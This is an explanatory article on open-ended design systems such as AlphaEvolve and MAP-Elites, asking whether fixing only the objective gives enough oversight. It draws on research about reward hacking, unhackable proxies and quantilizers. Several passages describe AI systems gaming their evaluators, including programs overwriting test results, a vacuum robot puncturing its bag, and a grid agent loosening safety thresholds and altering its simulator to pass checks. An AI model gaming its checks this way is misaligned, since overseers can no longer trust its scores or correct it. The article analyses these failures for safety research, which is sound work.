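# Is controlling only the objective enough oversight for open-ended design systems?

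## How open-ended design systems work and where people can control them

An open-ended design system is a computer program that generates candidate designs, tests them, and builds new candidates from the better ones. The designs may be robot bodies, electronic circuits, pieces of software or AI agents. People write the test and the rule that turns its result into a score. The program then repeats the cycle, often thousands of times, and usually no person looks at the individual candidates. The approach grew out of evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that borrows mutation and selection from biology. Engineers have used it to design antennas that NASA flew in space and circuits novel enough to patent. In newer systems, a large language model proposes the changes that used to be random.

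This division of labour raises the question of whether people who control only the score also control what the system produces. The answer depends on how the system uses the score and on what else people could set.

### The generate-and-score loop

Suppose a team wants a robot that walks fast. The team first needs a format for describing robots, say a list of numbers for the length of each leg, the weight of the body and the timing of each motor. All the robots that the program is able to produce in this format make up the *design space*. The team then writes an *evaluator*, here a physics simulator that builds a robot from its description, lets it walk for ten seconds and measures the distance. The rule that gives each robot a score is the *objective*, or in the language of evolutionary computation the fitness function. The program then works in a loop:

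1. It makes a first batch of robot descriptions at random.
2. The evaluator scores each robot.
3. The program keeps robots that score well and discards most of the others.
4. The *generator* makes new descriptions from the survivors, by changing a few numbers at random (mutation) or by joining parts of two parents (crossover). The new robots go back to step 2.

The generator in this loop needs only the scores, not an explanation of why a robot walks well. This makes the method useful for problems that nobody can write down as an equation, but it also means the search can get stuck. If every small change to a mediocre robot makes it slower, the program will keep that robot, even when a far better one is five or six changes away.

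AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs the same loop on computer programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the system, includes a diagram in which the human defines the "What?" and the system figures out the "How?". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that the user supplies: a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program (typically a naive one) and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. The system can change only the blocks of code marked by special comments in the starting program.

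In each turn of the loop, the system draws one program as a parent and a few others as inspiration from a database of earlier programs. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and the user's instructions, and a language model replies with edits to the parent. The system applies the edits, the evaluator runs and scores the resulting program, and the system adds the program and its scores to the database.

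*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) includes the problem of connecting 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a closed loop of three or four links. The evaluator counts the links and subtracts a penalty for forbidden loops. AlphaEvolve changes the network indirectly, by editing a program that either draws it or searches for a good one within a time limit. The program receives the score of the network it produces. People therefore decide how the network is scored, while the language model works one or two steps away from it.

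An AlphaEvolve run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. Google now sells access to the system. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists a limit of 100,000 programs and seven days per run, and lists Gemini 4 Argon as the default model for experiments created since late October 2026.

Keeping the evaluation function out of the system's reach prevents the program under test from rewriting the test, but other kinds of false success remain possible. InfoQ's *AlphaEvolve generally available* (2026) warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for example by producing fast code with errors that the tests miss. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the score rises without progress toward what the people running the system want.

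### Searching for a target and searching without end

According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the commercial version of AlphaEvolve evolves programs over many generations until it finds one that meets the required performance. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this directed search. They contrast it with open-ended search, where people set up conditions under which new kinds of design keep appearing, without specifying a final design. Their model is biological evolution. An early digital version was Tierra, a simulated world from 1991 in which self-copying programs shared a computer's memory and had no task except to survive and copy themselves. Parasitic programs evolved there, followed by programs that preyed on the parasites, although nobody had asked for either.

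"New kinds of design" is a loose phrase, since a random number generator also produces something new every time. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tightened it by bringing in an observer. On their definition a system is open-ended for an observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. The observer watches the outputs in order and uses them to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) stand for the error in predicting output number T after watching the first t outputs, and let E denote the average over chance. The outputs are novel if for every t, and every later T, there is some still later T′ with

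E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who stopped watching at time t would thus always find harder cases further on. The outputs are learnable if for every T, and any two earlier times t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In an open-ended system, studying more designs always improves predictions of later ones. Suppose an engineer who has studied 100 robot designs misjudges the speed of design 200 by 5 cm per second and that of design 300 by 8. The growing error means the designs are novel. If studying another 50 designs reduces the error on design 300 to 6, the designs are also learnable.

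A television showing random static fails this test because the viewer soon learns the statistics of static and then finds nothing new. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels also fails, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. The result depends on the observer too. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. The system is open-ended for a human student of engineering, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, who finds nothing new in them.

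The definition concerns a system's outputs and places no condition on its objective. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from. Its objective throughout was to win at Go. A system with a fixed, clear objective can therefore keep producing designs that nobody can predict.

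The design space has more influence on how long the surprises last. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty levels off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

### MAP-Elites and quality diversity

Quality-diversity algorithms keep the best design found of each of many kinds, whereas an ordinary search keeps only the best designs overall. The standard example is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in full. The user chooses a performance measure and a few features in which designs may differ, then divides each feature into ranges to form a grid. Each cell holds at most one design, and these designs make up the *archive*, from which the algorithm produces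 new ones.

In the walking robot example, the score is speed and the two features are height (short or tall) and weight (light or heavy), which gives four cells. The numbers below are invented.

The program begins with four random robots. Two are short and light, with speeds of 10 and 14 cm per second. Both belong in the same cell, so the program keeps only the faster one. A short, heavy robot (9 cm per second) and a tall, heavy one (6 cm per second) each go in their own cell. The cell for tall, light robots is still empty. The program then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes a changed copy of the robot in it, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight.

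- **Step 1.** The program picks the tall, heavy robot. The copy comes out tall and light and manages only 4 cm per second. Its cell is empty, so the program stores it, although it is the slowest robot in the archive.
- **Step 2.** The program picks the short, light robot. The copy is also short and light and reaches 12. The robot already in that cell reaches 14, so the copy goes.
- **Step 3.** The program picks the tall, light robot from step 1. This copy has shorter legs, falls into the short, light cell and reaches 19. It replaces the robot that reached 14.

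| Cell | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, light | 14 | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Short, heavy | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tall, light | empty | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tall, heavy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of scores | 29 | 33 | 33 | 38 |

The sum in the last row is commonly used to evaluate these algorithms. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists it along with the share of cells filled and the best single score.

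The fastest robot in this example descends from the slowest. A search that kept only fast robots would have dropped the tall, light one in step 1 and lost the route to 19. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment with a similar result, in which searching all cells together produced better designs in each cell than searching each cell separately.

People set both the score and the kinds of difference that count here. The choice of kinds can change the outcome even when the score stays the same. If the team had sorted the robots by height alone, without weight, the tall robot with a speed of 4 would have competed with the tall robot with a speed of 6. The program would have discarded the slower one, which was the parent of the robot that reached 19.

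Choosing the kinds by hand takes knowledge of the field, and a poor choice can miss important relationships, as *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) points out. Some newer methods therefore automate the choice. AURORA, for example, trains a neural network to compress the sensor data from earlier designs, then measures how different two designs are by the distance between their compressed data. *AutoQD* (2025) presents another method that discovers the kinds automatically. A team that uses such a method gives up direct control over what counts as different, and the score is again the main thing it sets.

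AlphaEvolve's database uses ideas from MAP-Elites. If the user's evaluator returns several metrics, such as accuracy and running time, the database keeps the best program on each, according to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*. Adding a metric therefore changes which programs can become parents, as well as how the finished programs compare.

### Where people can intervene

**The objective.** In AlphaEvolve, the user writes the objective as code, which Google Cloud's guide says must score every candidate without human help. If experts can only judge designs by eye, the guide suggests showing them pairs of designs, recording which they prefer, and fitting a statistical model to their choices to provide the score. It also advises giving any program with wrong answers a failing score, however fast it runs. If points for accuracy and speed were added together instead, a fast enough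 program could make up for its wrong answers.

Limits on the generator and the design space rule designs out before anyone scores them. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. AlphaEvolve could change only the function that ranks machines, which Borg applied only to machines with room for the job. A bad ranking function would have wasted capacity, but it could not have sent a job to a machine unable to run it. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". People can also choose the language model, the background material in its prompt and the format in which it writes designs.

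**The choice of parents.** MAP-Elites picks parents from the archive at random. Many other algorithms favour high scorers, while novelty search ignores the score and favours designs that differ from earlier ones. People can also pick parents themselves. Ecoffet and colleagues hope this could make open-ended search safer, but they name the amount of human attention it requires as the obstacle. AlphaEvolve gives its users more limited control by letting them set how often it draws parents from the programs with the best available trade-offs between metrics.

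**The release of a finished design.** People can check a high-scoring design before putting it into use. Before Google adopted the new ranking function for Borg, engineers tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, a method called *held-out evaluation*. They then introduced it across all the company's data centres. Later measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing resources, capacity that would otherwise have sat idle. When AlphaEvolve proposed a simplification to an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, the chip's designers checked that the circuit still computed the right results.

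*Objective-only control* uses only the first of these. People fix the objective and place no limits on how candidates are made or what form they take. This still gives them real control, because a design that does worse on the measured quantity cannot displace a better one of the same kind. But they do not control which candidates the generator proposes, which parents it makes them from, what a design looks like inside, how it achieves its score, or anything it does that the evaluator does not measure. Two robots that cover the same distance in ten seconds are equally good under the walking objective, even if one walks and the other rolls. A MAP-Elites grid gives people some further influence because it determines which designs compete with each other, but it does not forbid any design.

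By this standard, Google's own uses of AlphaEvolve had controls beyond the objective. The Borg project had a narrow design space and a test on unseen data, and human reviewers checked the circuit. Their good results are evidence for combining controls, and we need other cases to learn what controlling the objective can do alone.

### Three questions for judging control

Control can fail in more than one way, and a system that does well in one respect may do badly in another. Three questions keep the failures apart:

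- Are the winning designs what people wanted?
- Does the search avoid harm while it runs?
- Can people foresee, understand and stop what it does?

They overlap with the three categories of AI safety problems that Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind proposed in 2018: specification, robustness and assurance. Ecoffet and colleagues explain these with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the robot gets points for collecting dirt, it may puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. This is a specification problem, because the objective does not match the intended goal. If the robot breaks a vase the first time it encounters one, this is a robustness problem, because conditions differ from those in training. Assurance concerns whether people can understand the robot and safely switch it off.

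Whether the winning designs are what people wanted is mostly a question of specification. It is also partly a question of robustness, since nobody wants a design that works only in the simulator. The distinction affects which remedy to choose. Held-out evaluation can catch a vacuum cleaner that has merely adapted to its test rooms. It will not catch one that punctures its bag to raise its score if the new tests also count dirt collected, because the trick works just as well in a room the robot has never seen.

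Harm during the search fits the division less neatly. It comes closest to robustness, but the candidate that does the damage may be one that never wins and that nobody would have released. If people control only the objective, they can penalise dangerous behaviour only after it happens, because an evaluator has to run a design to score it. The penalty makes similar designs less likely later but doesn't prevent the first one. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it may matter a lot with a physical robot or a program that has access to live systems. Ecoffet and colleagues describe finding good designs without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, such as a controller that makes a robot damage itself, as an open research problem. As a simple precaution, Google Cloud tells AlphaEvolve's users to inspect each candidate's code before running it and to reject any that calls certain risky functions,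 such as those that execute text as code. This precaution goes beyond the objective because it limits the form of the designs.

The ability to foresee, understand and stop corresponds to assurance. Open-ended search is meant to produce surprising outputs, which makes them hard to foresee. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of such a system to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but does not specify products. Hughes and colleagues tie understanding to their definition of open-endedness. In their account, once outputs become too complex for people to learn from, people can no longer give informed oversight, and the system is no longer open-ended for them.

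AlphaEvolve does fairly well here. Its designs are code that engineers can read, which is one reason Google preferred it to a neural network trained by trial and error for the Borg task. The commercial service stores the source code and ancestry of every candidate, and users can pause a run. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends pausing if the scores show no clear trend after roughly 1,550 candidates. But nobody will read tens of thousands of programs, so in practice people study the few with the best scores. Pausing a run also stops only new candidates, so a design already in use stays in use until someone withdraws it.

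## What theory says a fixed objective can guarantee

Controlling only the objective can provide one strong guarantee. If the evaluator accepts only designs with a certain property, every accepted design has that property. This holds even if the generator is random, faulty or hostile, and no matter how many designs it tries.

### Exact checks

In a search for a small circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers, for example, the evaluator runs every candidate on all 65,536 possible input pairs (256 × 256) and rejects any that gives a wrong answer. Any circuit that passes therefore multiplies correctly, and engineers can rely on that without knowing how the circuit works or where it came from.

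Logicians call a check *sound* if it never accepts a bad design. The guarantee requires only soundness, so it holds even if the check rejects some good designs. The check does not ensure that the search will find a small circuit, or any circuit.

The guarantee covers only the properties the evaluator measures. If the evaluator checks that a circuit multiplies correctly but never measures heat, a circuit that overheats can still score highest.

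The check must also be exact. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need around 10²² years to try them all. An evaluator that tests circuits of this size by running them can try only a sample, so a circuit that fails on a few untested pairs could pass. The design must not be able to change the check either. A program that can write to the file where the evaluator keeps its results could pass without solving the problem.

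Finally, running the search must do no harm, because a sound check protects only the people who use accepted designs. A robot can injure someone during its test even if the check then rejects it.

### Checking arbitrary programs

When the designs are programs, Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, limits what an exact check can do. The theorem applies to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it.

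*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) bases its proof for AI programs on the halting problem, Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. For example, no perfect checker can exist for the property "sorts every list correctly", because it could be used to solve the halting problem. For any program M and any input, we can write a new program that first runs M on that input and then, if M stops, sorts a list. The new program sorts correctly if M stops and never returns anything if M runs forever, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether M stops.

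*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no verifier can certify the safe behaviour of a general AI system over all inputs. That goes further than the theorem, which rules out a checker that is right about *every* program but still allows proofs about particular ones, such as a proof that a program whose only line is "return 0" never deletes a file. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) adds a similar caution to its own statement of the theorem.

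A design system can work with much less than a perfect checker, because its evaluator can reject any program whose correctness it can't determine. One method, called proof-carrying code, is to require a proof with every program and reject any program without a valid one, even if it works. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one may be very hard. The checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, as proof checkers such as Lean do for mathematics.

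Requiring a proof of safety keeps out every unsafe program, but it also excludes some safe ones. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and these can include statements that a certain program is safe.

The other method is to restrict the language. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's written form, such as having at most 100 states, and a well-chosen limit on form can guarantee something about behaviour. If the language has no instruction for opening a network connection, no program in it can open one, provided the software that runs the programs has no flaw. If the number of repetitions must be fixed before each loop starts, and programs have no other way to repeat themselves, every program stops. Showing that a program also sorts correctly may still require a proof. Google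 used the same principle when it let AlphaEvolve rank only machines that had room for a job.

Both methods control more than the objective, because they also limit the form that designs can take. Exactly checking a program's behaviour on all inputs therefore usually involves some control over the design space.

### Scores that only approximate the goal

Most objectives measure something related to what people want, such as distance in a simulator, rather than checking for it exactly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimising such a stand-in could make things worse. They worked in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions and corresponds to a design. The *true reward* measures the intended goal, and the *proxy reward* is the score that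 the system optimises.

Let J(π) stand for the average total reward of policy π. A proxy is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy is unhackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the proxy score while making the result worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, is unhackable because it never ranks a worse result above a better one, though it scores some unequal results the same. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

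Whether a proxy can be hacked also depends on what the robot is able to do. So far the robot has either cleaned a room or left it alone. If it can instead clean each room with any probability, the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom becomes hackable, even though the objective hasn't changed. One policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, for a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, for a proxy reward of 0.4 and a true reward of 1.4. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although its true reward is much lower.

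The main theorem generalises this. On the set of all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case. The theorem holds because these policies form a continuous space, in which a small step in any direction leads to another policy. Unless the proxy and the true reward always rise in the same directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The same result holds for policies within any fixed margin of the best score, so excluding poor policies doesn't help.

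Unhackability is less restrictive for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor gives the same ranking as the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition, which is that the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. For example, if a set contains only two policies and A is truly better than B, a proxy can put A first, which matches the true ranking, put B first, which reverses it, or tie them, which makes the proxy constant, so no proxy meets the requirements. The result still holds outside these special cases.

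Any guarantee therefore depends on the design space as well as the objective, and a team that keeps its objective but lets the generator make more kinds of design can lose it. The theorem on finite sets also does not provide a way to find a safe score, which becomes harder as the set grows. Ten designs form 45 pairs that the score must not reverse, and 10,000 designs form almost 50 million. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the set of policies or controlling the optimisation, unless people give up optimising a reward altogether.

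Their definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of just two policies, even if the difference is tiny and no search would ever find them. A dishwashing score would also count as hackable because a robot could ignore the dishes and solve climate change instead. A hackable score may therefore still work well for years. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a narrower guarantee, which covers only two policies, a reference policy and the one that maximises a repaired proxy. The repaired proxy is unhackable on this pair, so if the new policy beats the reference on the proxy, it is no worse on the true objective.

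*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to the case where the scoring rule is right but the simulator is wrong. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. Exploitability is as hard to avoid as reward hacking when the set of policies is continuous, and harder when the set is finite, where no equivalent of the favourable theorem holds.

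The paper also limits how large the reversals can be. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the score counts rewards about T steps ahead. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what happens next (the total variation distance). If one policy scores higher in the simulator and the other scores higher in reality, the two margins cannot both exceed about T²δ. With an error of 0.001, this limit is 0.1 points out of a possible 10 for 10 steps and 10 points out of 100 for 100 steps, an increase from 1% of the scale to 10%. Actual reversals may be much smaller, but people have good reason to trust a slightly inaccurate simulator more on short tests than on long ones.

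### What the objective leaves out

A score can be accurate on everything it measures and still omit something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a world where several valued attributes compete for limited resources and a robot's objective includes only some of them.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The objective counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible course of the optimisation, with invented starting values and no value allowed below zero.

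| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the objective helps, because revenue and engagement start low and raising them is worth losing a little diversity. Later, the diversity lost matters more than the revenue and engagement gained. The score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when to stop.

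Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that under certain conditions the loss has no limit, whichever attributes the objective mentions and however the robot optimises them. One condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, typically because of diminishing returns. Another is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result also assumes that improving one attribute always uses up something the others need. A robot's speed and durability may well compete in this way, since both depend on where the weight goes, but its speed and colour do not, so a search for speed need not make the colour worse.

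The same model yields two remedies. The first is to prevent the robot from changing the omitted attributes. Every gain in score is then a real gain, provided the objective values the other attributes correctly. But preventing those changes is hard when nobody has a full list of what to hold fixed. The second is for people to keep revising the objective, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at that point. The guarantee then holds only if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. If the robot might sacrifice any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

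A longer objective might seem to solve the problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculated how much information a fixed objective needs in order to be safe for a very capable agent. In their simplest case, a share *s* of all outcomes is safe, any given outcome is attainable with probability *a*, and people want a safe result with probability *v*. The objective must then contain at least

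(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))] bits.

The expression in brackets reflects how hard it is to specify a safe outcome. The bound includes the factor 1/a because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, and so must list many alternatives. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable and people want a safe result half the time, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, a single outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

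The weak point of the bound is its assumption that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real instructions cover many outcomes at once. For example, "do not cut off the power" rules out countless outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes with the same value, and find that grouping helps little if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave other forms of generalisation to future work. Until those are studied, the bound is a warning about broad tasks in complex environments and is less relevant to a circuit search in a simulator.

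In their model, random behaviour is safe and harm comes from competence. They describe an agent that runs a power grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent loosens the safety thresholds and then changes the simulator to keep passing. An incapable agent would struggle to get any change accepted. They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information can improve on the starting point if people limit how strongly the agent optimises it. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists but does not specify it.

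### How often a search meets an exploit

Some simple arithmetic shows why the amount of search matters. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, a design that earns its score by reward hacking, and suppose it outscores every honest design. The search returns the highest scorer, so a single exploit among the candidates is enough to spoil the result. If the probability of an exploit is p and the search makes n independent tries, the chance of meeting at least one is

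1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For 100 tries this is about 1%. It passes 50% at around 6,900 tries, reaches 63% at 10,000, and exceeds 99.99% at 100,000, which is the limit Google Cloud sets for one run of AlphaEvolve.

Changing the generator changes these numbers even if the objective stays the same. For example, people might remove the candidates' access to certain files or use a language model that proposes fewer tricks.

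| Share of exploits | 100 tries | 10,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

With 100,000 tries, the same objective almost certainly leads to failure in the second row and to success in the last. Someone who looked only at the objective could not tell the two cases apart. These rates are invented, but researchers have measured how often AI coding agents exploit their tests.

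A small pilot run is poor evidence about a large one. If one try in 10,000 produces an exploit, a pilot of 100 tries will find none 99 times out of 100, yet the full run will almost certainly end with one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar point about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It distinguishes four ways this happens, the most dangerous of which is when something in the search space actively works against the measure. This tends to appear only under strong optimisation, but the paper argues that a large and rich enough space is bound to contain such strategies.

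The tries in a real search are not independent, so the chance of finding an exploit can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. If a partial exploit scores a little better than an honest design, the loop will select it and build on it, and the full exploit will arrive much sooner. If no partial version scores better, a search that builds on honest designs may never come near the exploit.

### Choosing at random from the top

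If the top-scoring design from a long search is suspect, people can choose another. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, developed this idea in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her *quantilizer* takes designs from a source people trust, ranks those designs by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top hundredth when q = 1%. It ignores the score when q = 100% and approaches an ordinary search for the maximum as q shrinks towards zero.

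The bound on harm takes only a few lines. Let D(x) be the probability that the trusted generator produces design x. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q. To make the remaining probabilities add up to 1, it has to divide each of them by q. The probability Q(x) that it picks design x is therefore D(x)/q for designs in the top fraction and zero for the rest, so for every design

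Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q.

(A design on the borderline gets a partial share, which is smaller still.) Now let c(x) be the harm that design x does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all designs gives

average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the generator.

With q = 10%, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the generator, and with q = 1%, at most 100 times. These limits don't depend on any assumption about the score, so they hold however wrong it is.

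In the earlier example, the generator produces one exploit per 10,000 designs, so 100,000 candidates include about 10. These 10 get the top scores, so they all land in the best 1%, which contains 1,000 designs. A random pick from those 1,000 has a 1% chance of being an exploit, which equals the bound. Picking the single best design would give an exploit more than 99.99% of the time. Generating more candidates doesn't change the 1%, because the numbers of exploits and other designs grow in proportion. But if the team sets q to 0.01%, the top group has only 10 designs, all of them exploits.

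*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related bound for an agent that receives false rewards in some situations. The agent first explores, then randomly picks one of the situations where it saw a high reward and stays there. This bound also guarantees nothing if all the high rewards the agent saw could be false.

This kind of safety reduces performance, since the quantilizer passes up the best legitimate designs along with the exploits. It also depends heavily on the generator, because the bound is a multiple of the generator's own expected harm. A bound of 100 times that harm may be acceptable if the harm is small, but it isn't informative if the harm is unknown. MIRI notes that the method does badly when ordinary choices already tend to have very good or very bad results.

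*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization if the score may greatly overrate designs but can underrate them only to a limited extent. If the score can underrate designs without limit, pure imitation of the trusted source or pure optimisation does better.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed scores, using recordings of human play as the trusted source. Programs that maximised the flawed score exploited it in all three games. A car meant to reach a finishing line parked on a hill, a hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball where it bounced forever. The quantilizers beat these programs on the true score in every game. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, and only with q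 = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The tests were small, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from staying close to human behaviour.

A more recent result gives people credit for a score that is roughly right. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r on the behaviour of a trusted reference policy. If a new policy raises the average proxy reward by m standard deviations, its true reward improves, also in standard deviations, by at least

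r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

where χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference. The first term is the gain to expect from the proxy, and the second is the most that its errors could take away.

For a random pick from the top fraction q of a generator's output, χ² equals 1/q − 1. If scores follow a bell curve, the formula guarantees that a pick from the top 10% is better on average than an ordinary design once the correlation exceeds about 0.81. The required correlation rises as selection gets stricter, to 0.96 for the top 1% and 0.994 for the top 0.1%. There is no guarantee for designs that the trusted generator would never produce, because a correlation measured on its usual output carries no information about them.

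The quantilizer's bound covers only one selection from one trusted generator. This is a serious limitation for the generate-and-score loop, which makes new designs from the ones it has selected. If a team picks a parent from the top 1% of designs, makes variants of it and picks again from the top 1% of those, each round can multiply the expected harm by 100. Two rounds can multiply it by 10,000, enough to make a harm that occurs once in 10,000 designs certain.

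## Arguments and experiments on steering an open-ended search

Proofs about proxy scores assume that people know what they want and have a score that roughly measures it. In an open-ended search, people may know only what sort of process they want to run, so they reward survival or novelty and hope something valuable turns up. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this indirectness makes open-ended search especially hard to control. Experiments on simulated robots, self-copying programs, bacteria and foxes give some idea of how hard it is.

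### Three levels of objective

Ecoffet and colleagues start from the *ideal objective*, which is what the people running the search want. It includes safety, since someone who wants a useful robot also wants nobody to get hurt. People then write *explicit incentives* into the algorithm, such as a score, a reward for novelty or a rule about which programs may copy themselves. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents acquire *agent incentives*, which are the things they pursue in practice. A search for circuits has only an ideal objective and explicit incentives, because circuits don't pursue anything.

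In a directed search, the explicit incentives nearly always restate the ideal objective. For example, a team that wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. The restatement may be faulty, but the team can check it by comparing the score with the goal. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentives are a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to the ideal objective. A team that hopes to evolve general intelligence might simulate a world in which organisms only have to survive and reproduce. That rule doesn't refer to intelligence, so the team can't use it to predict whether intelligence will appear, however carefully they write it.

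The guess can fail because the incentives lead somewhere else, for example to a world full of efficient parasites. It can also fail later, when agents move to a new world where a habit that raised their score in the old one does harm. Rewriting the incentives helps with the parasites but may not help with the habit, because two agents with the same score can have different habits.

### Evolution as a case study

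Ecoffet and colleagues examine biological evolution, which produced general intelligence, as if somebody had run it with beneficial intelligence as the ideal objective. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. Yet humans don't devote their lives to having as many descendants as possible. They have desires that used to lead to descendants, such as hunger and sexual desire, and can now satisfy some of them without having children, for example by using birth control. These desires can also become harmful when conditions change. For example, more people in rich countries die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

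Ecoffet and colleagues point out that such a mismatch, which AI safety research usually treats as a failure, also did a great deal of good for humans. People used reason, which evolved because it helped them survive, to question their desires and build institutions that serve other ends. A society that cared only about reproduction would have no use for most art or philosophy. If designers sometimes want agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them, tying agents as tightly as possible to a score may be the wrong aim for this kind of search.

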